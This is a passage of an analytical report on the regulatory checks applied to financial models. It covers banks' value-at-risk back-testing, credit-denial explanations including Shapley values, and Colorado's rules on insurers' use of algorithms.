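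However, the banks did not lose money overall. The US test uses hypothetical results, the profit or loss a bank would have made by holding the previous evening's positions all day. In March, the largest banks earned more from new trades than they lost on those positions.

The Basel Committee foresaw in 1996 that a sudden change in markets could cause many exceptions at once for a single reason, so the relief had some basis in the original design. But it weakens the incentive, because if banks expect supervisors to cancel penalties in a crisis, the count will matter mainly in calm years, when their models rarely have exceptions.

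### Discipline, caution or gaming

Nobody can say how much the test improved the models, because there is no good comparison group of banks that used their own models for capital without being tested. The evidence that the test made banks cautious is better, though still indirect. Supervisors penalize estimates that are too low but not those that are too high. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggested this as one reason for banks' high estimates, as did Manganelli (2001) in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*.

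Losses also looked small relative to the models' predictions for more mundane reasons. Banks' trading results included fees, which their models left out. Some banks also added up the value-at-risk of separate portfolios, as the rules required, which assumes that all of them have their worst day together. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit as a crude correction for fees, exceptions rose to about 1% of days on average, but the three most cautious banks still had almost none. These banks had less experience and simpler models, as one would expect if banks added a safety margin because they did not trust their own estimates.

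Caution of this kind makes a bank safer because the bank has to hold more capital. It also lets a bank pass the test with a poor model, if the margin is large enough. But a risk estimate three times too high is of little use to a manager who needs to know whether today's positions are riskier than last week's.

Even so, the trading models usually overstate risk outside crises, whereas the German credit models understate default rates. This may be partly because the trading models' errors are counted frequently and carry a fixed penalty, but loans and trading differ in too many other ways to be sure.

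### The rules in late 2026

The Basel Committee's revised trading rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, tie a bank's model-based capital to expected shortfall. This is the average loss beyond a given percentile, so capital reflects the size of extreme losses. As Abboud and colleagues explain, banks still count value-at-risk exceptions, which can raise the new multiplier from 1.5 to at most 2, again an increase of a third. Banks also count exceptions for each trading desk, and a desk with too many may have to switch to the standardized approach, a more conservative formula set by regulators. Supervisors can make allowances in a crisis, as they did in 2020.

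The Basel Committee's chapter *Internal models approach* also includes a profit-and-loss attribution test. A risk model tracks only some market prices and interest rates, so the test checks whether the daily profits and losses it calculates from them match those on the trading desk's actual positions. If a desk's positions gained $5 million on a day when the model could account for only $1 million, the model is probably missing something important. The Committee requires banks to run both tests for each desk every quarter.

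The attribution test makes better use of the data because it uses every trading day, not just the two or three worst. But it can't replace the count of errors, because a model might translate market movements into profits perfectly and still underestimate how large those movements will be.

Adoption of the new rules is uneven. The US agencies proposed new capital requirements on March 19, 2026, according to a law firm's summary on Columbia Law School's blog. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal had no implementation deadline. US banks remain under the older rule until a final one takes effect.

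The EU's version was due to apply in full from January 2027. In June 2026, the European Commission announced a temporary regime that would run until the end of 2029 unless EU governments or the European Parliament vetoed it within six months. *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (Reuters, 2026) describes this as a three-year delay to keep European banks from falling behind US and British competitors. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Commission was still settling its final reforms in early December.

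PRA policy requires UK banks to get permission to use internal models for each trading desk, and the PRA's proposals included the attribution test. But market-risk experts cited in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) say that small differences in the US rules together create a stronger incentive to use models.

Many banks may avoid the new tests altogether. Bank of Montreal and UBS, already under the new rules, both chose the standardized approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). In October, Bautzer (2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*) reported that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage banks to use internal models. Risk managers expect further reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly, and only on certain desks (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore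 models to past glory, risk managers say*).

The tests are probably not the only reason banks choose the standardized approach, since banks also compare the capital their own models would save with the cost of building and running them. But a bank that uses the standardized approach throughout faces no capital penalty for exceptions. It may still use value-at-risk to manage its traders, but supervisors put less pressure on it to check whether the estimates are right.

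## Explanations owed to people refused credit

A lender eventually learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Back-testing therefore misses almost all wrongful refusals. US law relies partly on applicants to catch these mistakes, and gives them a right to know why a lender turned them down.

### What lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The CFPB implements it through Regulation B. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal standards or a failing score is not enough, according to a passage of the regulation quoted on BankersOnline, a forum for bank compliance staff.

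The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a main reason even if it sounds odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice must include it. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, they can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

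The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers decisions based on credit reports, the files that credit bureaus keep on people's debts and payments. A lender that refuses someone because of a report must name the bureau that supplied it and explain the applicant's right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The law also applies to insurers, employers and landlords who use such reports.

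The two lists of reasons can differ because a credit score is often only one input to the decision. High card balances may have lowered an applicant's score the most, while the lender refused the loan because of low income. Disclosing only the card balances would satisfy the credit-reporting law but not the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

According to CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the notice is meant to help prevent and identify discrimination, and to let applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit. It seems better suited to the second purpose. Someone who has never missed a payment and receives a notice citing "delinquent credit obligations" has good reason to suspect that the credit bureau has confused them with someone else. Discrimination is harder to spot, because applicants see only the reasons for their own refusal and do not know whether the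 lender approved similar people of another race.

### Withdrawn guidance on algorithms

In 2020 the CFPB wrote that existing lending rules had "built-in flexibility" compatible with AI, as regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) reported. In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the much firmer position that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022).

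The 2023 circular dealt with the bureau's sample form, which includes a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. Some lenders might just tick the closest box. The bureau wrote that if an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped would probably have to disclose details such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

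The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, and they remained withdrawn in 2026, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's leadership argued that it should reissue lawful guidance only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens.

Unexplained refusals remained illegal after the withdrawal, because the Act and Regulation B require specific, accurate reasons and the circulars were policy statements that imposed no duties of their own. But lenders lost the bureau's examples, and they now have less reason to expect the bureau to pursue them over a vague notice. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the bureau restated the duty in a new "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. The description closely matches the 2022 circular,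 so the number may be a mistake.

### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

On April 22, 2026, the bureau published a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. It took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Under the old text, a neutral-looking practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The new text states that the Act contains no such test. A neutral criterion now violates the rule only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

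The bureau argued that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics covers only intentional discrimination. It also worried that lenders might have to balance race in ways that raise constitutional problems, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court had read similar words in employment law as covering discriminatory effects, and that regulators had applied the same reading to lending for about 50 years.

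Four organizations sued over the rule on May 27, 2026, filing the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026). Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis, so they have a commercial interest in the case. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime and that the final brief is due on January 12, 2027. The rule is therefore in force in early December 2026. According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau.

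Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Fair Housing Act allows them for mortgages, and some states, including New York and Illinois, allow them for other loans. Greenberg Traurig points out that private plaintiffs can also ask a court to reject the bureau's reading, because courts no longer have to defer to it. The change probably matters most for car loans and credit cards in states without such laws.

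The rule left the notice duty unchanged. NCLC lists it among the parts of Regulation B that the bureau did not change, and CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes the rule's main changes without mentioning notices. But the rule made the notices less useful against discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses someone because of the college they attended, and this factor excludes far more Black applicants than white ones without predicting repayment well. The lender must still disclose the factor, but under Regulation B the applicant now has to show that the lender intended to discriminate.

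### Choosing the main reasons on a scorecard

A notice can point an applicant to the wrong problem even if every statement in it is true. To rank the reasons for a refusal, a lender has to compare each factor with a baseline. In the hypothetical scorecard below, the passing score is 210. The applicant scored 180, so the lender refused the loan.

| Factor | Maximum points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who barely passed | This applicant |
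|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 100 | 45 | 38 | 40 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Payment record | 120 | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 28 | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 350 | 243 | 212 | 180 |

Subtracting the applicant's points from each benchmark gives three different rankings.

| Factor | Points below the maximum | Points below the average applicant | Points below those who barely passed |
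|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | **60** | 5 | −2 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 50 | **30** | **20** |
| Payment record | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 13 | 9 |

When the applicant's points are compared with the maximum for each factor, the top reason for refusal is a short credit history. But hardly anyone gets full points for that factor, and this applicant did slightly better on it than the people who barely passed. When the points are compared with either average, the top reason is high card balances. The difference matters because the applicant can only wait for their credit history to lengthen, but could gain 30 points and reach the passing score by paying down their cards to the average applicant's level.

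The official commentary accepts either average as a benchmark, along with any other method that produces substantially similar results. It does not mention the maximum, and a lender that used the maximum here would have trouble showing that its results were similar. Even the two accepted benchmarks give different second reasons, the payment record under one and recent applications under the other. A lender could list all the factors when there are only four, but when there are a hundred, the benchmark determines which ones the applicant hears about.

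### Shapley values for machine-learning models

In a machine-learning model, the effect of a missed payment may depend on how much the person owes, how long they have had credit and many other things, so there is no column of points to subtract. Many lenders and software vendors deal with this using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them into a widely used tool for explaining predictions.

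Suppose a model estimates a 5% probability of default for the average applicant and 20% for an applicant who differs from the average only in having high card balances and a recent missed payment. High balances alone would raise the estimate to 9%, and the missed payment alone would raise it to 8%. Together they raise it by 15 percentage points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. The share of the increase attributed to each factor therefore depends on which one the analyst adds first.

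| Order | Added by high balances | Added by missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Balances first | 4 points | 11 points |
| Missed payment first | 12 points | 3 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 8 points | 7 points |

The two values add up to the full 15 points, and high balances become the top reason by a small margin. With n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

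where the sum covers every possible group S of the other factors and |S| is the number of factors in the group. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the factors in S take the applicant's values and the rest take values from a comparison group. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

A model with 1,000 variables has more than 10^300 such groups, so software has to estimate the values or use shortcuts that suit the type of model. The values also still depend on the choice of benchmark. On an ordinary scorecard, where points add up, each variable's Shapley value is the gap between the applicant's points for that variable and the comparison group's average. For the applicant above, comparing with everyone who applied would therefore again give a different second reason from comparing only with people who barely passed.

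Related variables cause more trouble, because the software has to fill in the factors outside S to calculate v(S). If it draws them at random from other people, the model may have to score a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history, a case absent from its training data. If it draws only realistic combinations, it can give weight to a variable that the model does not use but that is correlated with one it does. Listing that variable in a notice would be awkward, since the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored.

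Lenders also have to translate variables into reasons, and how they group the variables can change which reason comes first, even with the same model and the same Shapley values. Suppose 20 variables describe card balances in slightly different ways and each adds 0.3 points to the estimated risk, while a single variable for missed payments adds 2 points. Missed payments come first if the lender ranks each variable separately, but card balances come first if it groups the 20 balance variables, which together add 6 points.

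### How accurate the explanations are

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, and researchers at Stanford tested open-source explanation methods and tools from seven companies in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They applied them to credit models ranging from simple to complex. One test changed the factors a tool had picked out and measured how far the model's prediction moved. If the tool had found the factors that really drove the prediction, the prediction should move a lot.

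Some tools did this reliably, even for complex models. Others did worse, no single tool was best at everything, and different tools could pick different factors for the same applicant. The study is good evidence that some machine-learning refusals can be explained. It is weaker evidence about the notices people receive, because the companies volunteered and knew that researchers would check their results.

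CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports that examiners found some auto lenders had not validated that their method of choosing reasons for refusing credit gave accurate results. Some of these lenders' models used more than a thousand variables. The examiners told the lenders to test the method, much as a bank's validators are supposed to test a credit model. The lenders rewrote their policies and submitted reports on their testing, which examiners were still reviewing at the time of publication.

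This finding does not show that the reasons were wrong. The bureau did not publish a count of inaccurate notices or disclose how many lenders it examined. It could have estimated an error rate by checking each stated reason in a sample of a few hundred refusals against the lender's model.

The examiners who reviewed credit-card lenders found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants, and their analysis suggested that the way lenders had built or used their models contributed to the gap. They then built alternative models with free software and the same type of algorithm the lenders used. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. Outside reviewers searched for similar alternatives at the online lender Upstart.

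The examiners ordered the card lenders to search for such models themselves and to document the business need for each model that produced disparities. The lenders began setting up processes to do this, but the bureau did not report whether any of them switched models. The instructions rested largely on disparate impact, so the 2026 rule has removed most of their basis in Regulation B.

A refused card applicant would not have learned about those alternatives from a notice. An accurate notice describes only the model the lender used, and a better model might have approved the same person.

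### Earnest and the Apple Card

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects and had sent some refused applicants inaccurate notices. One model had used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and oversee them better. No court ruled on the allegations.

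Here both the notices and the lending were allegedly faulty, but better notices alone would not have revealed the disparity. A notice that cited the college's default rate might have annoyed an applicant or made them suspicious, but someone had to compare many decisions to show that the factor hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more.

The Apple Card case involved bad explanations but no finding of unlawful lending. Apple launched the card in 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions. That November a software entrepreneur complained online that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns, and other couples described similar gaps. Customer-service staff could not explain the difference, which made the algorithm look sexist.

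New York's Department of Financial Services analyzed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. Many of the couples involved had assumed that sharing their finances would give them the same credit profile. But one spouse may have a mortgage and several old cards in their own name, while the other has only been an authorized user on them. The department criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, and noted that lending based on credit history can perpetuate past inequalities.

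The notice rules did not address the couples' main complaint. Under Regulation B, a lender generally owes no statement of reasons to someone who accepts a lower limit than they hoped for, because this does not count as an adverse action. A clear explanation might have prevented much of the anger, but it would not have changed the limits. To determine whether the lender had discriminated, the department had to examine its credit decisions.

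### Whether notices help people correct mistakes

Credit reports do contain mistakes for people to find. The Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their reports from the three big credit bureaus and published the results in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). About 26% found at least one error that might matter. After they filed disputes, 21% of all participants had a report changed and 13% saw a score change. The corrections moved about 5% of participants into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper car loan.

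These participants had more help than most refused applicants get, because the researchers went through the reports with them. In a 2015 follow-up study, researchers contacted 121 participants whose disputes the bureaus had not fully resolved in their favor. Nearly 70% still believed at least one disputed item was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Some may have been mistaken, but a right to dispute helps people less if they find the process exhausting.

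Far fewer people check their reports without prompting. The CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) found that fewer than one in five people obtained a copy of their report each year. In 2011, the bureaus held files on more than 200 million people and received about 8 million contacts disputing information, so at most 4% of people disputed information with them that year. These figures are old, and free credit-monitoring apps have since made checking easier.

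Many errors make no difference to a score, and someone who isn't applying for credit has little reason to correct them, so the gap between 26% and 4% does not mean that everyone in it gave up a chance of a loan. A refusal should give people a much stronger reason to look for errors, which is the best argument for sending the notice then. But the dispute figures do not separate people who had just received a notice from everyone else.

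There is better evidence that credit information can change behavior. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. The lender told a randomly chosen group by e-mail that they could view their credit scores online. Those borrowers then made fewer late payments and had slightly higher scores than the rest. Survey answers suggested that the e-mails worked partly by correcting people who had overestimated their scores.

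The average effect was small, as one would expect from an e-mail that many people ignore. Unlike people who receive an adverse-action notice, the borrowers in the experiment had not just been turned down, and they learned a number instead of a list of reasons. A refused applicant might pay closer attention, or might be discouraged and throw the letter away.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the notice. Lenders across the country have had to give reasons since the 1970s, so there is no obvious group of similar applicants who received none. A lender could still run an experiment by randomly sending some refused applicants the legal minimum and others a fuller explanation, such as how many points each factor cost them. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group disputed an error, got it corrected and later qualified for a loan.

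Research would also need to look at lenders, because the duty to explain refusals may have most of its effect before anyone applies. A lender that must disclose "type of shop" as a reason may drop that variable or choose a simpler model that it can explain. This could protect applicants from arbitrary or embarrassing criteria, but if the simpler model predicts less well, some could be refused loans they would otherwise have got. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

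The bureau had planned to require lenders to report their reasons for denying small-business loans, which would have let researchers compare the reasons that similar firms received from different lenders. On May 1, 2026, it dropped that requirement, along with one to report loan prices, to reduce lenders' costs.

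## Colorado's rules on insurers' algorithms

In 2021 Colorado passed a law meant to make insurers check their own decisions for discrimination, which applicants can rarely detect from a single refusal. More than five years later, insurers must send the state yearly reports on how they govern their models, but the state has not adopted a method for checking their decisions for discrimination.

### The 2021 statute

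The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) concerns outside information that insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting, the process of deciding whom to insure and at what price. Its examples include credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership, education and social media. The law bans insurers from using such data, or models built on them, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. As with disparate impact in lending, an insurer can break the law without intending to discriminate. Consumer groups supported the bill for this reason, writing in the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *Consumer Letter in Support for SB21-169* (2021) that insurance practices may inadvertently perpetuate racism.

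Discrimination is unfair under the statute if the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, and the outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs. Suppose a credit-based score raises one group's car premiums by 20%. If the group's claims also cost 20% more, the insurer has a good defense. If they cost only 8% more, it probably does not, but the statute gives no figure for how closely prices must follow costs.

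The legislature left the details to the state's Division of Insurance, which had to consult insurers and consumers and then write rules for each type of insurance. The division's *You're Invited*, an early invitation to those consultations, described the law as one that "holds insurers accountable for testing." But the statute does not require insurers to ask customers about their race. JD Supra's *Insurers Need to Do Their Homework* advised insurers to ask the state how they could test for a correlation with race if they had not recorded it.

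Anything insurers file under the law is confidential. Members of the public can't get it through an open-records request, and plaintiffs can't use it in a private lawsuit. The insurance commissioner may publish aggregated or anonymized data but does not have to.

### Annual reports without test results

The division began with a governance regulation for life insurers, which it adopted on September 21, 2023, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023). The current version, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, requires 13 components from a life insurer that uses outside data, and 11 of them begin with the word "documented". The components include written principles, a governance group drawn from departments such as legal and underwriting, an inventory of models and data sources,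 and a process for handling complaints. The statute protects many groups, but the regulation requires insurers to look only for discrimination by race.

Some of these duties could improve a model. Insurers must monitor how their models perform over time, and an insurer that lists all its data sources for the first time may find one it cannot justify.

Each year the insurer summarizes its compliance in a report of no more than ten pages, signed by an officer who attests that the insurer complies. If the officer can't, the insurer must send a plan for correcting the problem. Compliance includes describing the tests that the insurer ran under the division's requirements, with the results and any remedies. Because the division has set no testing requirements, an officer can truthfully attest to compliance even if nobody at the company has ever compared approval rates by race.

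| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | The governor signs the law |
| September 2023 | The division adopts the governance regulation and, a week later, publishes a draft testing regulation |
| April 2024 | First test results would have been due under the draft |
| October 2024 | The division waives the description of testing for that year's reports |
| December 2024 | Life insurers' first annual reports are due |
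| October 2025 | The governance rules extend to car and health insurers, and the division waives the description again |
| June 2026 | The division waives it until a testing rule exists |
| July 2026 | Car and health insurers' first annual reports are due |
| December 2026 | Life insurers' third annual reports are due |

The second waiver, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), covered only the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. The division said it would expect later reports to describe the insurer's testing. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, and dropped that expectation for life, car and health insurers until it adopts a testing rule for their type of business. There is no sign that it has adopted one since, so the reports due on December 1, 2026, did not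 have to describe any testing.

The 2025 amendments also made part of the governance rules depend on the missing test. Insurers must have controls to remedy unfair discrimination if they detect it through testing that the division has established. The regulation doesn't require a remedy for discrimination found in other ways, although the statute's general ban still applies and the division can investigate any insurer's models.

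An earlier draft of the amendments would have required insurers to evaluate their outside data for bias and disparities and document the results. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) reports that the division removed this requirement from the final text. The division kept a requirement that data be credible, relevant and appropriate for their purpose, which an insurer might satisfy without looking at race.

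### How the proposed test would work

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, published in September 2023, set out a test for life insurers in four steps.

1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their first name, surname and address, using four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.
2. Compare approval rates for each of the first three groups with the rate for white applicants. The comparison may allow for age, gender, tobacco use, type of policy and amount of coverage. If a difference is statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, go to step 4.
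3. Compare prices per $1,000 of coverage in the same way. If a difference is statistically significant and at least 5% of the average price, go to step 4.
4. Look for the variables responsible. Fit a statistical model of approvals or prices with all the insurer's variables, then fit it again with estimated race added. If the weight on any outside variable changes, that variable is unfairly discriminatory and the insurer must fix the problem.

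The first step uses a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial makeup of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts for the first name and neighborhood. Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with the surname are Black and 60% are white, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 2 to 3. Suppose also that the first name is 1.5 times as common among Black people as among white people, and that the neighborhood contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The odds become 2/3 × 1.5 × 3 = 3, or 3 to 1, which is a 75% probability that the applicant is Black.

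The draft called for a yes-or-no variable for each group, which seems to mean that the insurer has to replace the 75% with a single label for the applicant. A quarter of the applicants like this one would then have the wrong label.

### How wrong labels distort the gap

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 Black and 9,000 white applicants. The method wrongly labels 300 of the Black applicants as white and 300 of the white applicants as Black, so its count for each group is still correct. The table shows the effect on approval rates in two cases. In the first, the mislabeled applicants are typical of their true group. In the second, an applicant's address affects both the label and the insurer's decision. The 300 white applicants labeled Black live in poorer areas and 80% are approved, while the 300 Black applicants labeled white live in richer areas and 90% are approved.

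| | Mislabeled applicants are typical | Mislabeled applicants differ |
|---|---|---|
| True approval rate, Black applicants | 84% | 87% |
| True approval rate, white applicants | 90% | 90% |
| **True gap** | **6 points** | **3 points** |
| Approval rate, applicants labeled Black | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| Approval rate, applicants labeled white | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| **Measured gap** | **4.0 points** | **6.3 points** |

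In the first case, the errors mix the two groups and make them look more alike. The true gap is above the 5-point threshold, but the insurer measures 4 points and can stop testing. In the second case, the true gap is below the threshold, but the insurer measures more than twice the true gap and has to keep testing.

An analyst who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct the first kind of error. Black applicants make up 70% of those labeled Black and 3.3% of those labeled white, a difference of about 67 percentage points. Dividing the measured gap of 4.0 points by 0.67 gives the true gap of 6. But the same correction would turn the 6.3 points in the second case into 9.5, even further from the truth. To correct that case, the analyst would have to know how the mislabeled applicants differ from the rest, which is hard to find out without asking some applicants their race.

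### Objections to the test

Debevoise warned that inferring race this way has a significant error rate, though it gave no figure. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association that supported the aim of the law, pointed out that insurers could reach different conclusions by using different census data, or by using probabilities instead of assigning each person a single race. These are good reasons to report a range of results but weaker reasons not to test, because insurers have no complete record of race to use instead. The division could measure the errors by asking a sample of applicants to state their race voluntarily and comparing their answers with the inferred race.

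The actuaries also worried that small insurers would have too few applicants for the test to detect real gaps. Suppose a company approves 80% of 30 Black applicants and 90% of 300 white ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly 10% of the time, so it is not statistically significant at the draft's 5% level and the company can stop testing. With ten times as many applicants, the same gap would easily be significant. The draft partly addresses this by adding each year's applications to earlier ones, but a small insurer might need many years to collect enough. The actuaries also noted that very large samples can make trivial gaps significant, though the draft's 5-point threshold already screens out most of those.

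Another objection is that the draft's first comparisons leave out health history, as the actuaries noted. A life insurer may refuse more applicants from one group because more of them have a serious illness. But those comparisons are only a screen, and the fourth step includes medical information. An insurer with a good explanation for the difference would have to do extra work but could still present its evidence.

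The fourth step is the weakest part of the draft. The actuaries explained that adding any variable to a statistical model often changes the weights on the others. Under the draft, a credit score would count as unfairly discriminatory even if adding race to the model only moved the score's weight from 0.50 to 0.49. Nearly every outside variable would probably fail. A minimum size for the change would help, and the actuaries offered to help the division choose one.

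The draft also includes no test of whether a variable predicts deaths, although the statute's definition depends on losses. An accurate predictor of mortality could therefore fail because its weight changed slightly, while a useless variable that raised Black customers' prices by 4% could pass because the gap was under 5%.

The American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association, had already called the division's early governance proposal "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable, according to Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) reports that the council presented its own draft of a testing regulation on June 17, 2024. The draft would let insurers choose how to infer race. In its July comments, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed this flexibility,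 including the option of using several methods to get a range. But an insurer free to choose one method could pick whichever gave the smallest gap between racial groups, unless the rule required it to choose in advance or report the results of every method.

The actuaries doubted that life insurers receive enough applications from Colorado for a reliable test, since life insurance is optional. After a meeting in September, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) added that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test because they depend on many things besides the model. That objection makes sense if the test is meant to locate a fault in a model, but customers pay the premium, and the statute covers pricing as well as underwriting.

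None of these objections explains why three years passed without a revised draft. The division could have fixed the fourth step or started by testing the first three, which would at least have produced some data on approval rates.

### Car insurance and the gap in Washington, D.C.

Car insurance should be easier to test because many more people buy it and make claims. In 2025 the division planned to collect data from car insurers to help it write a testing rule. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025) advised the division to compare premiums with losses separately for each type of coverage, and to match them carefully. Data collected only through July 31 can miss later claims on a six-month policy that started on July 1, and serious injury claims may take years to settle.

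Even simple discounts are hard to compare across companies. One insurer might multiply the price by 0.8 for drivers with a certain characteristic and by 1 for everyone else, while another uses 1 and 1.25. Both charge the second group 25% more, but only the first seems to offer a discount. The actuaries suggested collecting each customer's latitude and longitude so that the division could add census data, and letting insurers choose whether to send any race estimates they already had.

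The division does not appear to have published results from this work, or any other measure of racial gaps in Colorado insurance. The nearest comparable figure is from Washington, D.C., where Black drivers paid about 1.46 times as much as white drivers on average, according to Carrier Management (2024). The figure covers policies with one car and one driver, which make up 64% of the district's car policies. *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, from the district's insurance regulator (DISB), identifies several actual or potential reasons for the higher premiums that Black and Hispanic drivers paid.

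Insurers replied that the study confirmed their pricing was not based on race or unfairly discriminatory. The 1.46 ratio cannot settle whether the pricing was unfairly discriminatory. Under Colorado's definition, that would depend on how much of the difference reflected higher expected claims and how much came from factors that track race without predicting claims equally well. Still, the study shows that a regulator can obtain and publish a measurement of the gap, which both sides can then debate.

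### Other states

Most other states have asked less of insurers. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state could issue as its own, and about half have done so. The bulletin calls for a written program to govern AI and encourages insurers to test for errors and bias, but it does not prescribe a method or a threshold. Insurers in those states are therefore in much the same position as insurers in Colorado, but they have less to file.

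The NAIC has also surveyed car, home, life and health insurers about how they use and govern AI. A survey can show how many insurers say they test for bias. But an insurer can answer yes whether it runs a crude check once a year or tests every model before launch, and it doesn't have to reveal what it found.

Examiners may learn more by questioning individual companies. The NAIC made AI model governance a priority for 2026, and *NAIC Sets 2026 Priorities on Capital, Data, and AI* lists a pilot among the planned work. The regulators have since expanded their pilot for evaluating insurers' use of AI to include machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. If examiners ask every insurer for test results in the same format, the pilot could produce the comparable figures that the surveys lack.

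Connecticut may go further by also requiring insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, December 4, 2026). Colorado's experience suggests the proposal will have little effect on discrimination unless the final rule specifies what insurers must compare, or at least makes them disclose what they compared.

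### Judging the rules without published outcomes

Nobody outside the division and the insurers can tell whether Colorado's rules have made any approval or price fairer, because the published record shows only what insurers had to document and when. That doesn't mean the rules failed. An insurer may have dropped a doubtful variable while compiling its inventory, or tested its models privately and fixed what it found. In environmental regulation, compulsory planning does seem to have reduced pollution.

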